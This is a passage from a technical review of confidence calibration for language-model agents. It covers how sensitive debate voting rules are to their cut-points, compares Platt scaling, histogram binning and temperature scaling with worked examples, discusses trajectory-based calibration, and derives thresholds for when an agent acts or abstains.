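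Chen and colleagues have a partial defence against the charge of tuning. They used the same weights on all seven benchmarks and report that the weighted vote beat a majority vote on every one, but they give the comparison with raw confidence for only two. Both teams also ran larger tests, in which their systems still beat other debate methods. Sun and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. None of these larger tests included a version without the confidence rule.

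### When a rule looks robust because it does little

Even when agents disagree, most changes to the voting weights don't change the winner. ReConcile's published weights differ from one of the alternatives only for confidences from 0.9 up to but not including 1.0, which get a weight of 0.8 in one set and 0.9 in the other. With three agents, the two sets can produce different winners only when one set gives an exact tie, such as when an agent with confidence 0.9 disagrees with two agents that share an answer and have confidences of 0.8 and 0.7.

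Yet the two sets of cut-points differ by two questions on GSM8K, scoring 0.85 and 0.83. Either such ties were fairly common, or the two sets were scored on different discussions and the gap may be due to chance. If chance can produce a gap that large, it could also produce the gain over raw confidence, which is half the size.

CortexDebate is insensitive to the cut-points because of how its agents choose partners. Each agent reads the partners whose scores are at least average, so multiplying every partner's score by the same number doesn't change which partners it reads. If all the agents start with a confidence of 0.9 or higher, a top cut-point of 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7 gives them all the same reliability, so each agent picks the same partners in the first round in all three cases. Later rounds differ only slightly, because unadjusted confidences enter the average.

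Two of the settings differ only in their lowest cut-point, which is 0.3 in one and 0.2 in the other. This affects the results only when an agent states a confidence below 0.3. Such low values are probably rare, as they were in the models that Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled. Yet the two averages differ by 0.26 points, a third of the rule's gain. If CortexDebate's agents also rarely stated such low values, most of that difference is noise.

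Other design choices had larger effects. Removing intimacy and self-orientation from CortexDebate's partner score lowered the average by 2.7 points, more than three times as much as removing the confidence rule. In Ji's debates about whether evidence supports a claim, agents were right 83.6% of the time on one dataset when they could see the full history of earlier rounds, and 78.8% when it was hidden. Accuracy changed by at most two points when Ji varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Ji concludes that these single runs do not establish a temperature effect.

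Adjusting confidence scores can matter more when they decide more of the answers. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) paired GPT-4o mini with Phi, a small Microsoft model, and reports that Platt scaling raised the pair's accuracy on MMLU from 0.801 to 0.835. Two models that disagree have no majority, so confidence settled every remaining disagreement. The study measured confidence from token probabilities. It gives this result as an example, so the gain may not be typical.

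### A small change can reverse a vote

Individual decisions can depend on the cut-points even when average accuracy is stable. Suppose one agent answers "yes" at 0.95 and two answer "no" at 0.79. ReConcile's rule gives "yes" a weight of 0.8 and "no" a weight of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so "yes" wins. If the two agents state 0.80 instead, each gets 0.5, and "no" wins by 1.0 to 0.8. This change of one percentage point reverses the result, though it would raise the pair's total log-odds only from 2.65 to 2.77.

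The choice of weights can also decide the vote. The next table applies all five sets of weights to one agent with a stated confidence of 0.95 and two with 0.7. The two agents at 0.7 would get the same weights if they had stated 0.79.

| Voting weights | One agent at 0.95 | Two agents at 0.7 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 (published rule) | 0.8 | 0.6 | The one |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | The two |
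| 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | The one |
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Tie |
| 1.0, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | The one |

Accuracy under these five sets differed by at most three points on either dataset. Accuracy can change little even when votes reverse, because the reversals can cancel out. If new weights correct five answers and make five others wrong, ten people get a different answer but accuracy stays the same.

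The cut-points at 0.8 and 0.9 matter more because models favour a few round values, so many stated confidences can fall exactly on them. Chen and colleagues print sample answers from their three models with and without the examples meant to convince other agents, and four of the six stated confidences are exactly 0.8 or 0.9. ChatGPT gave the same answer both times, but its confidence rose from 0.8 to 0.9, which would raise its voting weight from 0.5 to 0.8.

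Models tend to state their confidence in round numbers, so moving the cut-point from 0.80 to 0.81 would reclassify every answer at 0.8, while moving it from 0.81 to 0.84 might affect almost none. Dai and Wang found that models still preferred round numbers on scales with irregular ranges, so changing the scale is unlikely to prevent this clustering.

### A threshold used to edit the model

In October, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) published a similar sensitivity test in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* for a method that edits the model. The method sorts up to 40 sample questions into four classes by whether the model was right and whether its confidence reached a threshold. It then looks for attention heads that contribute to confident wrong answers, or that don't help with confident right ones, and switches off the few most influential ones. The threshold affects which examples guide the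 edit but does not directly adjust any confidence.

The researchers tried six thresholds on Llama-3.1-8B with MMLU questions, measuring confidence from token probabilities.

| Threshold | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.593 | 0.056 ± 0.010 | 0.181 |
| 0.3 | 0.606 | 0.064 ± 0.010 | 0.178 |
| 0.4 | 0.586 | 0.067 ± 0.011 | 0.176 |
| 0.5 (published setting) | 0.612 | 0.049 ± 0.009 | 0.174 |
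| 0.7 | 0.587 | 0.071 ± 0.010 | 0.187 |
| 0.9 | 0.593 | 0.070 ± 0.028 | 0.175 |

Ren and colleagues call the method relatively stable, but its worst ECE is 44% higher than its best. This difference may be due to chance, depending on what the ± values measure. If they mean that each ECE has a random error of about 0.01, six equally good thresholds would differ by about 0.025 from best to worst on average, which is more than the observed range of 0.022. If they instead describe single runs, the averages are more precise and the threshold may have a real effect.

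The method's advantage in ECE over a simpler correction is doubtful whether or not the threshold matters. Temperature scaling, which flattens or sharpens all of a model's answer probabilities by one fitted number, had an ECE of 0.057 on the same model and dataset. The head-editing method had a lower ECE only at thresholds of 0.5 and, barely, 0.2. The advantage therefore depends on choosing the threshold well, unless the threshold doesn't matter, in which case the 0.008 lead at the published setting is smaller than the noise. The Brier score is better evidence for the method, since it was lower than temperature scaling's 0.194 at all six settings.

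How researchers measure confidence can matter far more than the choice of threshold. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed but changed the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. This shifted the difference in ECE between token-based and stated confidence by 0.287, about 13 times the range across Ren's thresholds. A threshold tuned for one measure of confidence may therefore be wrong for another.

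### Designing an adequate test

Researchers should choose the rule on one set of questions and score it once on another, so that a setting that did well by luck on the first set gains no advantage. They should also include raw confidence and a majority vote in the final comparison to test whether the rule improves on them.

The comparison should be paired, and the report should give the number of answers each rule corrected and the number it made wrong. This takes little compute for ReConcile, because the weights affect only the vote. A researcher can save the discussions and recount the same votes under every rule, which removes the prediction noise from the comparison. CortexDebate needs new debates for each setting, because its rule changes which answers the agents read, so averaging several runs per question helps. In Wang's example of a coding test with 164 problems, pairing and averaging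 together reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

The number of questions needed to detect a gain depends on how often the rule changes a result. Suppose a rule corrects 3% of answers and spoils 2%, for a gain of one point. Detecting that gain with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 3,900 questions by Miller's formula. If the rule corrects 1.5% and spoils 0.5%, the same gain takes about 1,600. Related questions provide less information than independent ones. This matters for SQuAD because several of its questions share a passage. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on another reading test.

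Experiments should vary the cut-points and the weights they map to separately. For ReConcile, an experiment could keep the weights at 0.5 and 0.3 while moving the cut-point between them from 0.75 to 0.85, then return the cut-point to 0.8 and change the weights. The cut-points tested should fall on either side of the confidence values the agents state most often. Reporting how often each value occurs and how many votes were split would show how much the rule could have affected the results.

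Showing that the cut-points do not matter takes a separate test, because a study may fail to find a difference only because its sample was small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study of changes in model behaviour, uses an equivalence test. In such a test, researchers decide beforehand the largest difference they would count as negligible, then check whether the whole plausible range of the true difference falls within that limit. For a voting rule, the limit might be one percentage point of accuracy.

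The same study also compares two samples from an unchanged model to show how much they differ by chance. It cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so this check is worthwhile. For CortexDebate, it would mean running the published setting twice, with new debates each time. A test should also include a change large enough that its effect should be detectable. For ReConcile, that could be always following the most confident agent, which lowered accuracy on StrategyQA by about four points. A test that misses that drop can't show that smaller changes to the rule are harmless.

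## What can a correction fitted to past results do?

A fitted rule gets its numbers from a record of the agent's stated confidence on past tasks and whether it succeeded at each one, unlike the hand-set tables in ReConcile and CortexDebate. Someone has to check the answers to build that record. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, also require that the checked examples be separate from the model's training data and come from the same distribution as the tasks the rule will adjust.

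The most common methods are Platt scaling, histogram binning and temperature scaling. We can compare them using the same agent as before, which states 0.9 on 60 tasks and succeeds on 36 of them, and states 0.7 on 40 tasks and succeeds on 12.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling puts the confidence through an S-shaped curve with a slope a and an intercept b:

adjusted confidence = σ(a·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

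The function σ turns any number into a probability. The input x can be the stated confidence p itself or its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Fitting finds the a and b that minimize log loss on the past tasks. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the curve gave to the actual outcome. A success adds 0.51 to the sum being averaged if the curve gave it a probability of 0.6, and 2.30 if the curve gave it 0.1.

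The example agent states only two confidence values, so a curve with two adjustable parameters can map 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.3 exactly. In log-odds, the inputs are 2.197 and 0.847, and the outputs are 0.405 and −0.847. The slope is therefore 1.253 / 1.350 = 0.928, and the intercept is 0.405 − 0.928 × 2.197 = −1.63. If the input is the raw confidence and the output is still in log-odds, the slope is 1.253 / 0.2 = 6.26 and the intercept is −5.23.

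Both curves fit the 100 tasks equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer either. But if the agent later states 0.99, the log-odds curve returns 0.93 and the raw-score curve returns 0.72. If acting is worthwhile only above 0.75, the choice of curve determines whether the agent acts. The curves differ because log-odds stretch the top of the scale. The step from 0.9 to 0.99 is almost twice as long as the step from 0.7 to 0.9 in log-odds, but less than half as long in raw confidence.

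The small number of past tasks adds more uncertainty. Even if the log-odds curve has the right shape, fitting it to 100 tasks leaves a 95% range of about 0.68 to 0.99 for the corrected value of a stated confidence of 0.99. For the raw-score curve, the range is 0.54 to 0.86.

A stated confidence of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so a programmer using the log-odds form must first cap it. In the example, capping at 0.99 gives an adjusted confidence of 0.93, and capping at 0.999 gives 0.99. The choice of cap matters for agents that often claim near-certainty, as Gemini 3 Pro did before starting software repairs.

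With few examples, the slope becomes unreliable. If the record had only 12 tasks at 0.9 and 8 at 0.7, the less confident group would succeed more often by chance about 7% of the time, and the fitted curve would reverse the ranking. If every task at 0.9 succeeded and every task at 0.7 failed, the log loss would keep falling as the slope grew, and the curve would approach a jump from 0 to 1. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) guards against this with a penalty that pulls the slope towards 1 and the intercept towards 0, the values that leave the confidence unchanged.

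Reversals seem uncommon with adequate data. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted the log-odds form to stated confidence for 22 combinations of model and task, and the slope was positive in all of them.

### Histogram binning

Histogram binning divides the confidence scale into bins and replaces each confidence with the success rate of its bin:

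adjusted confidence = past successes in the bin / past tasks in the bin

The result is a table of cut-points like ReConcile's, but its outputs come from data. The bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of tasks. Equal-count bins work better for uneven data, but an agent that repeats a few values can still fill only a few bins. For the example agent, ten requested bins would merge into two.

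Some equal-width bins may have no past tasks. *CalArena*, a large comparison of calibration methods (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), gives an empty bin the overall success rate. For the example agent, a stated confidence of 0.5 would then become 0.48, while 0.7 would become 0.3.

When agents favour round numbers, the corrected confidence can depend on which bin a boundary value goes in. If 0.9 goes in the bin above it, a stated 0.99 falls into the same bin and becomes 0.6, but if 0.9 goes in the bin below, 0.99 falls into an empty bin and becomes 0.48.

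The correction for each bin is estimated only from that bin's tasks, so the method needs more data than Platt scaling. If a bin has ten tasks and a true success rate of 0.6, its estimated success rate has a standard error of 15 percentage points. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* requires at least ten tasks per bin, so its smallest permitted bins give rough estimates.

### Temperature scaling

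Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling for classifiers, which give every possible answer a score, called a logit. The method divides all the logits by one fitted number, the temperature T, before turning them into probabilities:

probability of option k = e^(z_k / T) / Σ e^(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal without changing which option scores highest. Fitting the temperature requires the logits and the correct answers.

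Temperature scaling is hard to overfit because it fits only one number. On a set of images in 100 categories, it cut one network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, compared with 2.7% for histogram binning. Matrix scaling, an extension of Platt scaling that has thousands of adjustable numbers when there are 100 categories, raised ECE to 25.5%. Guo and colleagues attribute such failures to overfitting a small set of examples.

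Temperature scaling works less well on a single stated confidence. The formula becomes σ(log-odds / T), which is Platt scaling with the intercept fixed at zero. A confidence of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and no temperature can lower a higher confidence below 0.5. In the 100-category classifier, by contrast, a very high temperature would bring the top probability close to 0.01.

For the example agent, the best temperature is about 12.4, which lowers a stated confidence of 0.9 to 0.54 and one of 0.7 to 0.52. The resulting Brier score is 0.249, barely better than the 0.250 from always stating 0.5. More data would not help, because the method cannot output 0.3, the correct value for the less confident group.

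| Stated confidence | Platt, log-odds | Platt, raw score | Ten equal-width bins | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The agent has a record only at 0.7 and 0.9. Every other row is an assumption built into the method.

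### Comparisons of the methods

Tests on language models mostly favour Platt scaling. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), it had the lowest error in five of six comparisons, which covered three kinds of confidence and two measures of error. Temperature scaling did worst overall. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also found temperature scaling generally ineffective, but with its larger training sets, histogram binning came within 0.01 to 0.03 of Platt scaling's expected calibration error (ECE). The choice between Platt scaling and histogram binning therefore matters most when examples are scarce.

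CalArena covers nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data, but none on language models. Platt scaling on log-odds was among the three best methods for yes-or-no predictions. On one large group of datasets, Platt scaling on raw scores made predictions worse than no correction. This is some reason to prefer log-odds, but only results from tasks where an agent stated 0.99 can show whether that confidence should be corrected to 0.93.

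Berta and colleagues also found that binning methods ranked well on ECE but often worsened the Brier score, because merging different confidences discards information. ECE also favours methods that fit a smooth curve, such as Platt scaling. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that grouping predictions can only lower the measured calibration error. The measured error of their recalibrated image classifiers rose when they used more groups. A near-zero ECE after Platt scaling may therefore be partly due to coarse grouping.

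### Collapse to the average success rate

If an agent's stated confidence barely separates success from failure, the best Platt curve is nearly flat and gives every task about the same confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) then approaches zero, even though the output gives little information about any one task. Berta and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a rule ignores its input and always returns the average success rate.

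*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compared several ways of predicting the success of three open coding models on command-line, database and Python tasks. One used calibrated token probabilities. Another, the action representation probe, averaged the model's internal activity over the points in a run where it chose an action, reduced the average to 64 numbers, and fitted a logistic model followed by a Platt curve.

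DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solved 35.6% of the 971 Python tasks. The last row below is calculated from that rate.

| Prediction of success | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated token probabilities | 0.002 | 0.230 | 0.520 |
| Internal activity | 0.040 | 0.179 | 0.784 |
| Always 0.356 | 0 | 0.229 | 0.500 |

The token-based prediction had an expected calibration error (ECE) 20 times lower than the probe's, but it was no better than giving the same number every time. An operator with time to check 100 of these tasks by hand would learn almost nothing from it about which to pick. The probe's predictions were slightly less accurate on average but far more useful for making that choice.

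The Brier score measures both calibration and how well the stated confidences separate successes from failures, so Berta and colleagues judge a correction by how much it lowers the Brier score on new data. It also helps to report the Brier score for always predicting the average success rate p, which is p(1 − p), because a correction that doesn't beat this score has added no information about individual tasks.

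### Calibrated confidence in a debate

A Platt curve with a positive slope keeps one agent's answers in the same order of confidence, but fitting a separate curve to each agent can change which of two agents has the higher confidence. Suppose agent A is right 60% of the time when it states 0.9, and agent B is right 75% of the time when it states 0.8. If they disagree at those confidence levels, A has the higher stated confidence, but B has the higher adjusted confidence.

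In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi describe ConfMAD, a debate system in which they paired GPT-4o mini with either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4. Both agents first answer alone, then take turns replying to each other for two rounds. Each sees the other's adjusted confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, and is instructed to pay special attention to it. The final answer comes from the agent with the higher confidence in the last round.

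The researchers tested stated confidence and token probabilities. They adjusted both with Platt scaling on the raw score and with histogram binning, and used temperature scaling only on token probabilities. The benchmarks were BIGGSM (difficult calculations), BIG-Bench Hard or BBH (varied reasoning), MMLU, and MATH (competition problems). They fitted the corrections on a separate set of 200 questions for BIGGSM and 1,000 for each of the others, then tested them on 400 questions from BIGGSM, 2,000 each from BBH and MMLU, and 1,000 from MATH.

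The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | No confidence | Stated, raw | Stated, Platt | Token, raw | Token, Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: BIGGSM | 62.1 | 60.8 | 65.5 | 62.7 | 63.2 |
| Llama: BBH | 73.0 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 74.8 | 76.3 |
| Llama: MMLU | 78.3 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 80.4 | 83.3 |
| Llama: MATH | 69.3 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 71.9 | 71.1 |
| Phi: BIGGSM | 69.3 | 70.8 | 73.0 | 69.4 | 74.7 |
| Phi: BBH | 73.8 | 76.0 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
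| Phi: MMLU | 80.5 | 82.9 | 83.4 | 80.1 | 83.5 |
| Phi: MATH | 75.5 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 78.5 |
| Average | 72.7 | 75.1 | 76.3 | 74.4 | 76.0 |

Using raw stated confidence raised average accuracy by 2.4 points, and Platt scaling added another 1.2. Most of that second gain came from BIGGSM, the smallest test set, where a single accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Across the other six settings, Platt scaling added less than half a point. For token probabilities, sharing confidence added 1.7 points and calibrating it added 1.6.

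Adding confidence to the debates changed both the discussion and the way the system makes its final decision, but most of the gain came from the discussion. Without confidence, the system takes a majority vote and breaks ties at random, so it chooses randomly whenever its two agents disagree. Replacing that random choice could raise the system's accuracy by itself, but the agents' own final answers improved too. Across both pairs and all four benchmarks, an individual agent's accuracy averaged 72.4% in debates without confidence and 75.6% in debates with Platt-scaled stated confidence.

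The instructions might explain part of this. Agents that saw confidence scores also read that a low score was a reason to examine an answer further, and this advice may have helped regardless of the scores. A debate with the same instructions but shuffled confidence scores would separate the two effects.

Better calibration did not reliably lead to better decisions. After Platt scaling, expected calibration error in the final round averaged 0.03 for token probabilities and 0.095 for stated confidence, yet the debates using stated confidence were slightly more accurate. When GPT-4o mini and Llama gave different first answers on MMLU, the correct agent had the higher stated confidence in 48% of cases before Platt scaling and 69% after. Accuracy after the debate rose by only 0.2 points.

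Histogram binning gave an average accuracy of 74.1%, which was worse than leaving stated confidence alone. Its ECE was near zero on the questions used to fit it but averaged 0.23 in the final round, the same as raw confidence. Lin and Hooi fitted every correction on first-round answers, then also applied it after the agents had read each other's arguments. By then, the same stated confidence can correspond to a different accuracy, so this result may reflect the change of setting as well as the weakness of binning.

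### Using the whole run

Two runs can end with the same confidence after very different histories, and a rule that also sees the history can separate them.

Suppose the example agent's confidence dropped sharply partway through 30 of its 60 tasks at 0.9, and that it succeeded on 12 of those 30 and 24 of the other 30. A rule that took the drop into account could output 0.4 for the first group and 0.8 for the second, instead of 0.6 for both. If the corrected confidence for the 40 tasks at 0.7 stayed the same, AUROC on all 100 tasks would rise from 0.64 to 0.72 and the Brier score would fall from 0.228 to 0.204.

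Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, apply this idea in a method published in January, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). It doesn't use the agent's stated confidence. It summarises the token probabilities from every step of a run in 48 features:

| Type of feature | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | average change in confidence between steps, largest drop |
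| Position | 14 | confidence and spread at the first and last steps |
| Stability | 10 | average volatility within steps |
| Structure | 5 | number of steps, tokens per step |

HTC uses a logistic model, which multiplies each of 48 features by its own weight, adds the results and an intercept, and turns the sum into a probability with the same sigmoid function σ as Platt scaling. Platt scaling has only one input and one slope. One version of HTC keeps all the features but penalises large weights. The reduced version uses a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, which drops those features.

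Zhang and colleagues prove that giving a predictor the whole history as well as the final confidence cannot raise the lowest achievable Brier score. The best prediction is the success rate among runs with the same features, and its expected squared error is the remaining variation in outcome among those runs. Extra information can reduce that variation but not increase it. But the proof concerns the best possible predictor, and a model fitted to a few hundred runs can mistake chance patterns for real ones.

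They tested HTC on eight benchmarks, with about 500 runs for most and 165 for GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require planning and several tools. Each model made predictions for runs outside its training data. These are the results for the reduced version:

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 | 14.4 |
| HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.182 | 0.729 | 7.6 |
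| StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.136 | 0.665 | 15.2 |
| MATH500 | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.816 | 15.2 |
| GPQA | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 | 23.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.059 | 0.117 | 0.749 | 13.8 |
| HLE | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 | 8.2 |
| GAIA | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 | 4.8 |

(The number of features is an average over several fits.)

Using all 48 features gave a lower AUROC on seven of the eight benchmarks. On GAIA, which had the fewest runs, using all of them gave a Brier score of 0.265, worse than always predicting 0.5. More flexible models also did poorly with little data. On SimpleQA, neural networks and decision trees trained on 100 to 400 runs had larger and more variable errors than HTC.

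The most useful features depended on the task. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, features from the first and last steps had most of the weight. On SimpleQA, where the agent usually searches and then gives a short answer, the weight was spread across features for changes between steps, stability and position.

HTC ranked runs better than the simpler measures on the three benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues give a full comparison. On GPQA, AUROC was 0.593 for stated confidence, 0.614 for last-step token probabilities, and 0.706 for reduced HTC. In the same order, the figures were 0.655, 0.699 and 0.752 on SimpleQA, and 0.614, 0.604 and 0.644 on HLE, a set of very hard expert questions.

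The improvement in calibration is harder to judge, because the simpler measures were corrected only with temperature scaling. On HLE, last-step token probabilities had an ECE of 0.686 before temperature scaling and 0.436 after it, compared with 0.031 for reduced HTC. These scores imply that the agent succeeds about 10% of the time. If temperature scaling cannot bring any confidence below 0.5, the ECE must be at least 0.4. Always predicting 10% would give a Brier score of about 0.09, the same as HTC's. Most of HTC's apparent advantage on HLE therefore comes from learning that the agent usually fails, which Platt scaling could also have done.

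The GPQA results are better evidence that the features help. The reported scores imply a success rate of about 39%, so always predicting that rate would give a Brier score of about 0.24. Reduced HTC had a lower score, 0.213.

The labels also contain errors. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each final answer was right, and its judgments matched those of human experts 90% to 95% of the time. On HLE, where only about one run in ten succeeded, even a few wrong labels could noticeably change the results.

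### The general calibrator on GAIA

Zhang and colleagues also trained a general calibrator on the seven other benchmarks together and applied it to GAIA without further training.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-step token probabilities | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.607 |
| General calibrator, all features | 0.128 | 0.250 | 0.636 |
| General calibrator, reduced | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |
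| Trained on GAIA, all features | 0.169 | 0.265 | 0.620 |
| Trained on GAIA, reduced | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |

The reduced general calibrator had the lowest ECE, and Zhang and colleagues call it a promising "universal reliability layer". But the reduced model trained directly on GAIA had a better Brier score and AUROC, despite learning from far fewer runs. The general calibrator's Brier scores of 0.245 and 0.250 are about what an agent would get by stating 0.5 on every task. The calibrator corrected much of the overconfidence on a new benchmark, which is useful when nobody has checked any results there, but it gave only limited help in identifying failures.

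The features seem more predictive when tested on the seven training benchmarks combined. AUROC was 0.843 with all 48 features and 0.783 with just the five that describe the length and structure of a run. When a separate model was trained on each benchmark, AUROC with all the features never exceeded 0.79. The combined set mixes easy and hard benchmarks, so a model can rank many runs correctly just by identifying the kind of task they came from.

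Mammen and colleagues independently tested HTC on other models and tasks. It ranked runs better than calibrated token probabilities did in all nine combinations and had a better Brier score in eight, but its ECE was lower in only four. The advantage of using the whole run therefore seems real, and it lies mainly in separating successes from failures.

Methods based on the model's internal activity did even better, with the best AUROC and Brier score in every combination. Mammen and colleagues used either the action probe or a set of measures of how the model's internal state changed during the run. These methods require access to the model's internals, and HTC requires token probabilities. Platt scaling on stated confidence requires only the agent's answers and a record of which were right.

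## What happens when an agent acts only above a set confidence?

The best action threshold, the confidence above which an agent acts, follows from the payoffs. Suppose a right answer gains 1 unit, a wrong one costs k, and abstaining gains nothing. If an answer has a probability p of being right, acting on it gains on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

This is positive when p(1 + k) is greater than k, so the agent should act when

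p > k / (1 + k)

If a mistake loses as much as a success gains, the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.9 when a mistake loses nine times as much as a success gains, and to 0.99 when it loses 99 times as much. The threshold depends only on these gains and losses, so it is the same for good and bad agents.

This rule comes from Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can decline to answer. In Chow's version, as Lin and colleagues set it out, an error has a loss of 1, abstaining has a loss of λ, and the classifier answers when its probability of being right is at least 1 − λ. The two versions agree because, compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 unit and a wrong answer loses 1 + k. Dividing both losses by 1 + k, so that an error has a loss of 1, gives λ = 1 / (1 + k) and a threshold of 1 − λ = k / (1 + k).

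### When one step changes the next

Chow's rule covers a single decision in which the only alternative to answering is to abstain for a fixed penalty. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent's alternatives and their penalties change as it works. An agent that has already deleted a file can no longer avoid the damage by abstaining. Taking one more step before asking for help may show whether the agent needs it, but that step may be irreversible.

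The best decision can therefore differ between two runs with the same risk of failure. Suppose k is 1 and two agents each have a 0.6 chance of success, so continuing is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to each. Asking the user a question reduces the expected value by 0.1. The first agent has not committed to anything, and the answer would raise its chance of success to 0.9, so asking is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The second agent has already placed the order, and the answer would change nothing, so asking is worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Only the first agent should ask, but a threshold on the chance of success would produce the same decision for both.

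Whether an agent should hand a task to a person also depends on how well that person would do. An agent with a 0.7 chance of success should keep the task if an employee has a 0.6 chance, even if the employee's time is free, but should usually hand it over if the employee has a 0.95 chance. Lin and colleagues review a proposal by other researchers to compare the value of each possible intervention with the value of continuing, and note that methods for estimating the difference are not yet standardized. The comparison is right in principle, but it requires estimating what would happen after each intervention.

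### From 60 tasks to none

The threshold rule works well for a single decision if the confidence is accurate. The example agent states a confidence of 0.9 on 60 tasks and gets 36 right, and it states 0.7 on another 40 and gets 12 right. Recalibration changes the 0.9 to 0.6 and the 0.7 to 0.3. The table shows the agent's score with k = 1.

| Threshold | Tasks acted on, raw | Score, raw | Tasks acted on, adjusted | Score, adjusted |
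|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 | −4 | 100 | −4 |
| 0.50 | 100 | −4 | 60 | +12 |
| 0.55 | 100 | −4 | 60 | +12 |
| 0.65 | 100 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 60 | +12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct threshold is 0.5. With raw confidence, the agent acts on all 100 tasks and scores 48 − 52 = −4. With adjusted confidence, it acts only on the better 60 and scores 36 − 24 = +12.

Raising the threshold on adjusted confidence from 0.55 to 0.65 cuts the number of tasks the agent acts on from 60 to none. This drop does no harm if the higher threshold reflects a higher penalty, k. A threshold of 0.65 corresponds to a k of about 1.86, at which acting on the 60 tasks would lose 8.6 units, so the agent should abstain. The best decision switches at a k of 1.5, where acting on the 60 tasks is worth exactly zero.

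The jump leads to losses when someone guesses the threshold. If k is really 1, a threshold of 0.65 gives up all 12 units. It also leads to losses when the adjusted confidence is slightly wrong. The value 0.6 comes from 60 past tasks and has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the true success rate could easily be 0.55 or 0.65.

Recalibration can bunch confidence scores tightly together. A Platt curve fitted to GPT's ratings of its own software patches would move most of those ratings close to the average success rate of 0.35. A company using the recalibrated scores would accept nearly every patch at a threshold of 0.3 and almost none at 0.4.

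### When the best policy is never to answer

Bunching can lead an agent to abstain every time. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) found this in *Task-Aware Calibration* on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They tested four open models from the Gemma and Qwen families. For each question, they sampled 20 answers and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the confidence, rather than asking the model to state one. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a third of a point, and abstaining earned nothing, so the threshold for answering was 0.25. They adjusted the confidence with a generalization of Platt scaling and evaluated the adjusted confidence on questions they had not used for fitting.

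| | SimpleQA, raw | SimpleQA, adjusted | TriviaQA, raw | TriviaQA, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.19 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.18 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 30B | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

On SimpleQA, the adjusted confidence of the first three models never reached 0.25, so they abstained on every question and scored zero. Their average loss fell because they stopped giving answers that were nearly all wrong. Gemma 3 4B's average of −0.20 means at most about 10% of its answers were right, and it needed more than 25% to break even.

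Tomov and colleagues prove that perfectly recalibrating confidence and then applying the threshold gives the lowest average loss of any policy that uses only that confidence. For each group of questions with the same confidence, the best such policy answers them all if enough of the answers are right, and otherwise abstains on them all. If no group's answers are right more than 25% of the time, the best policy is to abstain on every question.

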